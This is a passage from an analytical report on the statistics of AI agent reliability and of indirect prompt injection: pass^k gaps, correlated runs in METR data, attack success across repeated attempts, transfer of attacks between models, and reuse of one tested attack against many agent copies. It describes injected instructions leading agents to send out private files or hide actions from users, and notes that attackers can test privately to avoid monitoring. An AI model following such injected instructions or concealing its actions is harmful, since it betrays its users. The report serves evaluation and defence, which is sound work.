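The paper's proposed diagnostic is the gap between measured pass^k and R^k. In the outage example, this gap is 29.8 percentage points for eight runs in one batch.

Unequal tasks alone can produce the same gap. A second agent that never experiences an outage could succeed 95% of the time on nine tasks out of ten and 5% of the time on the tenth, with all its runs independent given the task. Its average would also be 86% and its pass^8 59.7%, and the two agents would match for every other k too. The diagnostic therefore cannot distinguish an agent that needs a more reliable search service from one that needs help with a particular kind of task.

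Calculating the gap separately for each task does not solve the problem. Both the unbiased estimate of a task's pass^k and the power estimate depend only on how many of its runs succeeded, not on whether the successes came from one batch or from different days. The unbiased estimate is never larger than the power estimate, so the gap for a single task is always zero or negative, even when its runs are strongly dependent.

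The paper's tests do not show how often real gaps come from shared faults, because they used simulated runs, including traces generated from known models of seven agent frameworks. The paper lists tests on real SWE-bench and τ-bench traces as future work.

### Comparing runs within a batch and across batches

An evaluator can distinguish differences in task difficulty from faults that affect several runs by running each task several times in each of several batches and comparing pairs of runs. The table shows how often both runs in a pair succeed for each of the two agents above.

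| Pair of runs | Agent with outages | Agent with unequal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same batch | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Same task, different batches | 73.96% | 81.25% |
| Different tasks, same batch | 81.25% | 73.96% |
| Different tasks, different batches | 73.96% | 73.96% |

Running each task twice in a single batch would give 81.25% for both agents. Moving the second run to a different batch removes the correlation between the two runs' failures for the agent with outages, but leaves the other agent's figure unchanged because the task is still the same.

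The difference between the first two rows is the residual covariance. The residual correlation is this covariance divided by the difference between the average success rate and the second row. For the agent with outages, it is (0.8125 − 0.7396)/(0.86 − 0.7396), or 0.61 as before. For the agent with unequal tasks, it is zero. A real agent may have both problems, and the comparison still works because the cross-batch figure already includes the differences between tasks.

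For example, suppose a task passes twice on Monday and fails twice on Tuesday. One of the two same-day pairs of runs has two successes, and none of the four cross-day pairs does. If the task had passed once and failed once each day, no same-day pair would have two successes, but one of the four cross-day pairs would. Both records show two successes in four runs, so an evaluator who saves only the totals can't tell them apart. Averaging over many tasks can show whether runs on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, but four runs of one task are too little evidence to show this.

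Comparing pairs of different tasks can also reveal a fault that affects many tasks at once, even if each task runs only once per batch. Bjarnason and colleagues made repeated passes over SWE-bench Verified. If each pass had been its own batch, an outage like the one in the example would have cut one pass's score to a small fraction of the others. The scores differed by at most 6 percentage points between passes, so they show no sign of such a large outage, although a fault that affected only a few tasks could go unnoticed.

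### Pairs of runs in METR's data

Zhao made this comparison using METR's two public releases of run-by-run results. The first contains 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and the second 24,008 runs of 228 tasks, with some overlap. METR did not label batches, so Zhao grouped runs by start time and began a new batch after any gap of more than an hour. The comparison uses tasks that have both same-batch and cross-batch pairs. The "most capable models" are the five in the first release and the ten in the second with a 50% time horizon of at least 100 minutes.

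| Runs compared | Excess correlation within a batch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First release, all models | 0.008 | −0.111 to 0.120 |
| Second release, all models | −0.037 | −0.182 to 0.087 |
| First release, most capable models | 0.166 | −0.427 to 0.819 |
| Second release, most capable models | −0.114 | −0.349 to 0.074 |

The residual correlation averaged over all models is very unlikely to be as strong as the 0.61 in the outage example, but the test could easily have missed a weaker one. In Zhao's simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time, hardly more often than it would give a false alarm. For the most capable models in the first release, the interval is too wide to rule out even very strong correlation.

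Zhao also left out runs that ended in a fatal error, except in one check. This makes sense for studying the agent, but it may remove some of the outages that matter to users, for whom a crashed job is a failure whatever the cause.

### Why failure risk can seem to fall as a task goes on

Zhao needed to rule out shared faults to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. According to Zhao, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk per minute of human work explains METR's data well, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on.

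Unequal tasks can produce this apparent fall even if the risk on each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks are risky, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are safe, with a 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail. Most of these are on risky tasks, so the runs that remain are mostly on safe ones. The failure rate therefore drops to 20.5% among runs that reach the second hour and 14.8% among those that reach the third, although the agent has not become more reliable on either kind of task.

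The same thing happens when researchers compare separate tasks of different lengths, as METR does. With this mix of risky and safe tasks at every length, the agent succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks. Anyone who assumed that all tasks were alike would conclude from these figures that the second hour is safer than the first. Zhao proves that tasks with constant risks could by themselves produce METR's standard curve of success against task length if the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is at most a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. No curve of this kind can rule out a risk that rises during each task, however accurately researchers measure the curve.

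Repeated runs can show whether risk really falls during a task or only appears to because tasks differ. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 57.6% of the time, the same as the success rate for one run of a two-hour task. Constant risk on each task implies this match, as with the four-run horizons discussed earlier. If all tasks were alike and the risk really fell, two one-hour runs would both succeed only 52.6% of the time (0.725²).

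The number to look for in Zhao's model is how many times longer a task must be for one run to succeed only as often as two runs of the original task both succeed. This factor is 2 if risk is constant, larger if risk falls and smaller if it rises. A shared fault also lowers the factor, because it makes two runs agree more often, so it can be mistaken for rising risk. Pairing runs from different batches avoids this problem for faults that last only one batch.

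For GPT-5 in the first release, the factor is about 1.21 using all pairs of runs and 1.23 using only cross-batch pairs, where the 95% interval is roughly 1.1 to 1.45. The cross-batch estimates for the five most capable models in that release are all between about 1.2 and 1.35, with intervals below 2. In the second release, only five of the ten most capable models had enough cross-batch pairs, and three had intervals below 2. The evidence is also weaker on tasks whose human times came from people who did them. Using all pairs of runs on those tasks, none of the ten models in the second release had an interval entirely below 2.

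These results count against a falling risk for the first-release models, but they depend on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify:

- Runs in different batches are independent given the task, and each task has the same average success probability in every batch. A fault that lasts for weeks would violate this.
- Decisions about when to run a task, whether to repeat it and which crashed runs to exclude do not depend on the results.
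- The mix of easy and hard tasks, relative to their length, is the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- A long task behaves like a short task that continues for longer.

Selective repetition could distort the results considerably. In one of Zhao's calculations, a task's chance of entering the analysis equals its chance of failure, roughly as if people repeated the tasks that went wrong. The estimated factor is then 2.2 when the true value is 2. If tasks enter according to their chance of success instead, the estimate is 3.3. Both errors raise the estimate and make risk seem to fall, so neither would explain the low factors in METR's data, but other patterns of selection could push the estimate down.

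### A large test that found little dependence

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, looked for dependence between consecutive runs in a campaign of 30,820 simulated retail and financial jobs. Fixed programs, not language models, graded each result. For each of 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, the researchers put the results in the order the jobs ran and calculated the correlation between each result and the next (the first-order autocorrelation). Its absolute value never exceeded 0.055. Intermittent outages like those in the earlier example would have produced a correlation of around 0.6.

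The researchers also combined the correlations between runs up to ten places apart into a design effect. The largest design effect was 1.15, so ignoring it would make a confidence interval about 7% too narrow. Many were below 1. Even when the researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, their lower bounds on reliability fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

A slow change could have a large effect on an average and still barely show up in this test. Suppose an agent's failure rate is 36% for 3,000 runs and 42% for the next 3,000, because of a condition that varies at random between blocks. The correlation between neighboring runs is about 0.004, and adding up ten such correlations gives a design effect of 1.08. But all 3,000 runs in a block share the condition, so the true design effect for the overall average is about 12.

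There is some evidence against a change that large. The three main conditions ran one after another, with 6,000 jobs each, and all used the same first agent. That agent failed 39.4%, 39.3% and 37.9% of the time. The standard deviation of these rates is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 expected from independent runs. Three rates are too few to rule out smaller shifts.

The campaign took about four hours on a single day, so it cannot show differences between days or model versions. It would also miss a fault confined to one kind of job, such as a corrupted customer record, if other kinds of jobs usually ran in between. The order of the jobs also does not show whether two agents fail on the same job. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured that separately and found a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two agents running the same model, one of which received the other's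 output.

The test is therefore good evidence that short outages and leftover state had little effect in this campaign. The result could be very different for an agent that keeps a memory or relies on less stable tools.

### Negative dependence and drift

Runs can also be negatively dependent, so that one success makes another less likely. If two agents try to book the last seat on a flight and each is equally likely to get it, each succeeds half the time but they never both succeed, whereas the power formula gives a 25% chance that both do. Shared spending limits and request quotas can have the same effect, as can a memory that helps an agent avoid repeating its last mistake. In these cases, the power formula overestimates pass^k, and the correlated-trial theorem does not apply because the runs are not independent even when the shared conditions are known.

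Many runs can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If every pair of k runs has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), because the variance of the runs' total would otherwise be negative. For eight runs the limit is about −0.14, whereas positive correlation can reach 1. The design effects below 1 that Bhardwaj and colleagues found may reflect mild negative dependence or sampling noise.

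Drift, a change in the success probability from one run to the next, can also make joint success rarer than the average suggests. If p is 0.9 for the first run and 0.5 for the second, the average is 0.7, but both runs succeed only 45% of the time instead of 49%. In general, if n runs are otherwise independent, the average chance that two different runs both succeed is

(mean of p)² − V/(n − 1)

where V is the variance of p across the n runs. Zhao derives this formula and shows that positive correlation and drift can partly cancel. A measured residual correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that neither is present.

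The direction of the error depends on when the k runs take place relative to the change. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 50%. If four of eight runs take place before the update and four after, all eight succeed 4.1% of the time, less than the 5.8% calculated from the average rate of 70%. If all eight take place on the same side of the update, and either side is equally likely, they all succeed 21.7% of the time.

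Drift between batches also affects the cross-batch method. With one batch before this update and one after it, both runs succeed in an average of 53% of same-batch pairs and 45% of cross-batch pairs. The gap correctly indicates a difference between the batches, but the cross-batch figure is below the 49% expected from independent runs with a steady 70% success rate. In Zhao's analysis, such drift would raise the estimated factor and make risk seem to fall during a task, so it cannot explain the low factors Zhao found.

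## How the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email, shared document or other material that an agent will read while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions as though they came from its user, for example by sending private files to the attacker.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so security tests often report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of scenarios. Each scenario pairs a job for the agent with the harmful action the attacker wants. The measure is pass@k with the attacker's success in place of the agent's, so the independence formula, which puts the average attack success rate μ into 1 − (1 − μ)^k, usually overestimates it.

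### Published results and the independence formula

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark from attacks that expert testers had developed against leading models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38.2% within ten, which is close to the reported rate, and 99.2% within 100, which is far above it.

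The 63% probably also covers direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. For indirect attacks alone, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an attack success rate of only 16.5% against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, after Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected some grading errors.

Anthropic later stopped reporting this benchmark because its models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The table's last column applies the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

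| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of a successful attack for all three models. The error for Opus 5 is only one percentage point, and rounding accounts for some of it, since a true one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the comparison between companies is not exact.

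Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). However, Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Repeating one attack or trying different ones

An evaluator can make k attempts by repeating one attack, so that only the random choices in the agent's run differ, or by trying k different attacks on the same scenario. Anthropic used different attacks in its browser test of Opus 4.6, where the attacker wrote ten for each of 389 scenarios. In its coding and graphical-interface tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts per scenario and could refine its attack along the way.

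The method is less clear for the two Gray Swan benchmarks because Anthropic does not say how the attempts were chosen. It describes the result as the chance that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within k attempts, which suggests different attacks. But it also explains why it uses repeated attempts by noting that the outcome of an attack is not deterministic, which would be a reason to rerun the same one.

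The choice affects what a flattening curve means. Let p(s, a) be the chance that attack a works in scenario s. If the evaluator picks an attack at random and reruns it, the chance of success within k attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − p(s, a))^k

over all pairs of scenario and attack. The curve flattens if some attacks are much better than others, even if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. If the evaluator instead draws a new attack at random each time, the chance is the average over scenarios of

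1 − (1 − m(s))^k

where m(s) is the average of p(s, a) over attacks. Differences between attacks then no longer flatten the curve, but differences between scenarios still do. By Jensen's inequality, switching attacks in this way is at least as effective on average as repeating one.

Suppose a scenario has 40 possible attacks, about the average number in the newer benchmark, and one of them always works while the others never do. A single attack chosen at random succeeds 2.5% of the time. Running that same attack 15 times leaves the chance of success at 2.5%. Choosing at random each time, with repeats allowed, raises it to 31.6%, and trying 15 different attacks raises it to 37.5%. The independence formula also gives 31.6%, so it underestimates the risk from an attacker who never repeats a failed attack. In all three cases, the chance of success is at most the number of attempts times the one-attempt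 rate, here 37.5%. For Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, that limit is about 3%.

The browser test is the clearest evidence that some scenarios are easier to break than others, because it used ten different attacks in each scenario. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 6.4% succeeded. The independence formula predicts that about 48% of scenarios would be broken within ten attempts, but 18.8% were. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the formula predicts about 90%, but the measured share was 54.2%. These predictions are approximate because the models did not always reach the page that contained the attack.

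Another possible explanation is that ten attacks from the same attacker resemble one another and fail for the same reason. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could run a varied set of attacks several times each on every scenario, then compare how much results differ between attacks and between scenarios.

### Scenarios that fall quickly and scenarios that hold

A mixture of vulnerable and resistant scenarios can explain the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeds in about half of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34.1% of the total. Within 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds in almost every vulnerable scenario, and the overall success rate levels off at 63%.

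The remaining scenarios might instead be very hard, but not impossible, to break. With enough such scenarios, the share still unbroken would fall as a power of k, like the share of mathematics problems left unsolved in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

Suppose, for example, that an attempt succeeds 9% of the time in half of all scenarios, 0.9% of the time in a quarter, 0.09% in an eighth, and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and its success rate a tenth as high. Making ten times as many attempts then roughly halves the share of scenarios still unbroken, because the extra attempts mainly break the next group. That share therefore follows a power law in the number of attempts, even though the chance that any one scenario remains unbroken falls exponentially.

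| Attempts | Opus 4.5, reported | Equal scenarios | 63% vulnerable, the rest immune | Tail of ever harder scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | not reported | nearly 100% | 63.0% | 83.0% |

Both mixtures come close to the reported figures, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would break 63% of scenarios under one and 83% under the other. The limit from Singh and Singh described earlier allows an even wider range. If 37% of scenarios survive 100 attempts, between 0.005% and 37% should survive 1,000. So a curve that has flattened by the hundredth attempt does not show that the remaining scenarios are safe.

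If the 100 attempts were reruns of one attack, the same arithmetic applies to pairs of scenario and attack. The 37% would then include vulnerable scenarios for which the evaluator happened to pick an ineffective attack, and a different attack might succeed immediately.

### Differences between settings

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 differed so much between coding and computer use that an average would describe neither. In Anthropic's coding test, none of the 200 attempts per scenario succeeded, with or without safeguards. In a test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and no safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

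The graphical-interface test also shows differences between scenarios within a single setting. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be virtually certain to break every scenario within 200 attempts. The observed figure was 78.6%, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's later test of this kind used 14 scenarios, so three were apparently never broken.

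For Opus 5, Anthropic published both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table gives these results with extended thinking and without safeguards, along with the number of such scenarios the independence formula would predict. The last column averages the successes over only the scenarios that had at least one.

| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula | Success rate in broken scenarios |
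|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 | 1.7% |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 | 12% |
| Graphical interface, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Graphical interface, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 | 14% |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 | 43% |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 | 50% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding as in the graphical interface. However, the roughly 45 successful attacks in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 or so in the graphical interface were in one scenario.

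The division between vulnerable and resistant scenarios is sharpest in the browser test. For both models, close to half of all attempts succeeded in the scenarios with at least one success, while all ten attempts failed in each of the others. The division is less clear for Opus 5 in coding. A scenario with no successes in 200 attempts could still have a success probability of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, close to the 1.7% average in the scenarios with at least one success. Some of the 27 scenarios with no successes may therefore be vulnerable too.

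Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. But these tests also use different attacks in different settings, so a higher attack success rate in one setting does not prove that the setting itself is more dangerous.

### The average risk and the weakest scenario

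The independence formula overstates how many scenarios an attacker will break. For Opus 5 in the graphical interface, it predicts that the attacker will break nine of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts, but the attacker broke only one. The measured 7% is therefore a better estimate of the average risk across these scenarios than the predicted 66%.

The 7% average across the 14 jobs includes one job on which the attacker is almost certain to succeed. With a 7.5% chance per attempt, the attacker has slightly better than even odds after nine attempts and is virtually certain to succeed within 200. The average predicts the risk correctly only for an operator whose agent does a job drawn at random from the 14. The risk is much greater if the agent does the vulnerable job every day, and may be almost zero if it never does that job.

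Attackers can also choose their targets. If they know which scenario is weakest, the relevant risk is the risk for that scenario. Otherwise, they can try them all. An attacker who makes 20 attempts on each of the 14 scenarios, 280 in total, has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, even if 13 of the scenarios are impossible to break.

The same pattern could be hidden in the benchmark figures for Opus 5. If one of the 28 scenarios had a 5.3% success probability per attempt and the others had none, the averages would match the published figures of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. In that one scenario, the attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 56% of the time. The same averages could also come from several scenarios with smaller risks, so a developer would need the results for each scenario to know what to fix.

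The success rate for a single attempt can also be a poor guide to which setup is safer against a persistent attacker. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test of Sonnet 4.5, single attack attempts succeeded 41.8% of the time with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. The lower rate would delay an attacker, but within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios in both setups.

For Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate in the graphical interface from 17.8% to 9.7% for one attempt, but only from 78.6% to 57.1% for 200 attempts. If 20% of attempts succeed in a scenario, halving that rate to 10% lowers the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 89% to 65%, but over 200 attempts the attacker is still virtually certain to succeed. To stop someone who can try that often, a safeguard has to make each attempt extremely unlikely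 to succeed in every scenario.

Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards, which screen the material an agent reads and separately block dangerous actions, appear to do this for the attacks in its test. Attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards and in none with them. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar work, up to about 2% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable to these attacks at the 95% confidence level.

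### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. Anthropic warns that a model may resist known attacks but remain open to new ones. When it tested Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface with extended thinking, the original automated attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, and the success rate within 200 attempts against the same model rose to 78.6%.

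Opus 4.6's perfect coding score applies only to the attacks it faced, so it is limited evidence that the model is safe in coding. Anthropic had asked for a stronger attacker in the graphical-interface test because the old one had stopped finding weaknesses, but it reports no such change for coding. Five months later, its coding test of the newer Opus 4.8 found successful attacks in 23 of 40 scenarios with extended thinking and in 38 without it. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant than Opus 4.6, or the attacker may have improved.

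Even an automated attacker may not be fully adapted to the model under test. For the Opus 5 coding test, Gray Swan's attacker trained against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5. An attacker that trained directly against Opus 5 might find weaknesses that the earlier models did not have. The newer benchmark has a similar limitation, because its attacks come from a public competition against other models.

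An attacker who learns from failures can also make the chance of success rise faster than the independence formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. The chance of success within 15 attempts is then 72%, compared with 14% if every attempt stayed at 1%. The upper limit for k attempts, which is k times the first attempt's rate (here 15%), no longer holds either.

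Real attackers face some disadvantages that these tests leave out. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The effect of detection depends heavily on the scenario. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and each failure has a chance d of ending the attack for good, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

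a / (a + (1 − a)d)

If each failed attempt has a d = 10% chance of being detected, an attacker who keeps trying until caught has about a 45% chance of success in a scenario where 7.5% of attempts succeed, but only a 1% chance where 0.1% of attempts do. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually break both. Monitoring for failed attacks is therefore a strong defense in scenarios that are already hard to break, but a much weaker one in scenarios that are easy to break.

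## One attack used against every copy of an agent

An attacker who finds a working attack can use it on many agents instead of repeating it on one. A company with 10,000 users may run 10,000 copies of the same agent. The copies share the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and usually its instructions and tools. They differ in their users' requests, the other content they read, and the random draws that choose each token. If a malicious web page defeats one copy, only these differences can protect the next copy that reads it.

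### Ten thousand copies with a 0.1% failure rate

Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10 a day however closely the copies are related, because averages add up even when events are connected. Correlation changes how the failures are spread over days. If every pair of copies has the same correlation ρ, the number of failures among n copies, each with failure probability q, has variance

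nq(1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect again, with copies in place of runs.

| Correlation between copies | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Days with no failures | Days with 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 63% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last two columns of the middle row assume that the daily risk follows a beta distribution.

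A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice between two copies. If one fails, the chance that the other fails the same day rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The effect is much clearer across 10,000 copies. If they failed independently, there would be about 10 failures on a typical day. With the correlation, most days have few or no failures, but about one day in 40 has at least 100. Adding more copies doesn't even out the failures, because all the copies face the same conditions.

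If failure is fully shared, all 10,000 copies fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none fail on the remaining days. An operator with a year of records would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

### Choosing an attack that already works

An attacker can try many inputs on one copy of an agent, then send one that works to all the others. Suppose 0.5% of untested inputs succeed, and an input that has worked once works again 50% of the time. The attacker needs about 200 attempts to find a working input. Sending it to 10,000 copies would compromise about 5,000 of them. Multiplying 10,000 by the 0.5% rate gives a forecast of 50, which would be right if the attacker sent each copy a different, untested input.

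The rerun rate follows the formula for the chance that a second run of a task succeeds when the first did, μ + ρ(1 − μ), with attacks in place of tasks. Here μ is 0.5% and the rerun rate is 50%, so ρ, the ICC, is about 0.5.

The forecast of 5,000 is an average. If 1% of attacks work half the time and the rest never work, an attack that has succeeded once will defeat very close to 5,000 copies. If success probabilities instead follow a beta distribution with the same mean and ICC, one success leaves the attack's true probability almost evenly spread between 0 and 1, so any number of compromised copies from zero to 10,000 is about equally likely. More testing helps the attacker in this case, since an attack that has succeeded five times out of five would defeat 83% of copies on average.

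Private testing also weakens monitoring for failed attacks, a defense described earlier, because the failures happen on the attacker's own copy. The eventual victims would not see them, though a company that hosts the model might. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else sees them.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The rates in this example are close to those for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that Gray Swan organized with AI companies and government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business and household tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In one, attackers had to trick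 an agent sorting email into marking an urgent contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving out four pilot scenarios, contestants found at least one successful attack against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. These rates depend on the contestants as well as the models. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the attempts include rough drafts as well as polished attacks.

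To measure how often successful attacks work again, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on every model, including the one it had originally defeated. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again on their original model. The sample contained only 44 attacks for Opus, so a measured rate of 50% would be consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 64%.

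The rerun put the attack back into the same conversation, so the result applies to copies in the same situation. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

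Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% applies to attempted attacks, and most emails and web pages contain no attack. Multiplying that rate by the total number of inputs would therefore greatly overstate compromises on an ordinary day. It could also greatly understate them on a day when many agents read the same tested attack.

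### Attacks that carry over to other models

The same reruns show how well attacks transfer between models. The table groups attacks by the model they had originally defeated.

| Original model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | above 10% on each |
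| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that defeated Opus worked on other models about as often as they worked again on Opus. Attacks that defeated Qwen almost never worked on the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance, so an attack strong enough to defeat the most resistant model will usually defeat the others.

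The choice of scenarios probably adds to the asymmetry. Contestants defeated Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, presumably the easier ones to attack, so the 44 attacks that succeeded against it come mostly from those. The attacks that succeeded against Qwen come from a wider range. A fairer comparison would include only scenarios in which both models failed. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may inflate the transfer rates.

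The 2,679 attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus, 30% on Kimi K2 Thinking and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five or six times each model's success rate over all attempts. Selecting attacks that have worked on some model therefore helps an attacker, but testing on the target model helps far more, raising the success rate on Opus to about a hundred times its rate over all attempts.

Different models can also be vulnerable on the same tasks, even when the attack that works differs between models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts to adapt an attack to each agent and task. Adapted attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five. On 284 tasks (28%), they succeeded against all seven agents. If success on one agent were unrelated to success on another, that share would be between 6% and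 16%. Of the tasks where attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, about nine in ten also had successful attacks against every other agent, so some tasks are much easier to attack whatever the model.

### Templates that work in many scenarios

Some attacks need only small changes to work in a new scenario. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar successful attacks were, then grouped the near-duplicates. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one contestant, and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

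The 63 attacks cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so they don't show that a single attack works everywhere. The group also contains only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same template failed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan competition that provides a more direct measure. Over one month, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. The benchmark Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 came from this competition.

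Most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and scenario. But one template, with a gap for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of all scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These rates measure how far the template generalized across scenarios, though only on models that are now old. Attacks also transferred especially well between models from the same company. The researchers warned that such shared weaknesses could make different AI systems fail together.

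### Copies that serve different users

In a real deployment, copies of an agent meet the same attack in different conversations. One user may be planning a trip and another paying a bill when their agents open the same malicious page. The attack's success rate across users is an average over these situations, and it may be well below the rate in the one the attacker tested.

An attack can be much more effective when the attacker knows the user's conversation with the agent. *ContextLure* (2026) tested attacks written using a user's harmless earlier conversation. These attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard attacks. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the rates were 87.3% and 40.8%. Some of the gain may come from better-written attacks rather than from the context. An attacker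 who posts one page for thousands of unknown readers can't tailor it to their conversations, but can still exploit whatever the agents have in common.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) distinguishes two ways of reusing an attack. An attacker may keep one goal, such as a payment to a certain account, while users' requests vary, or may reuse the attack in entirely new tasks. Reuse in new tasks interfered more with what users had asked for, which could make the attack easier to notice.

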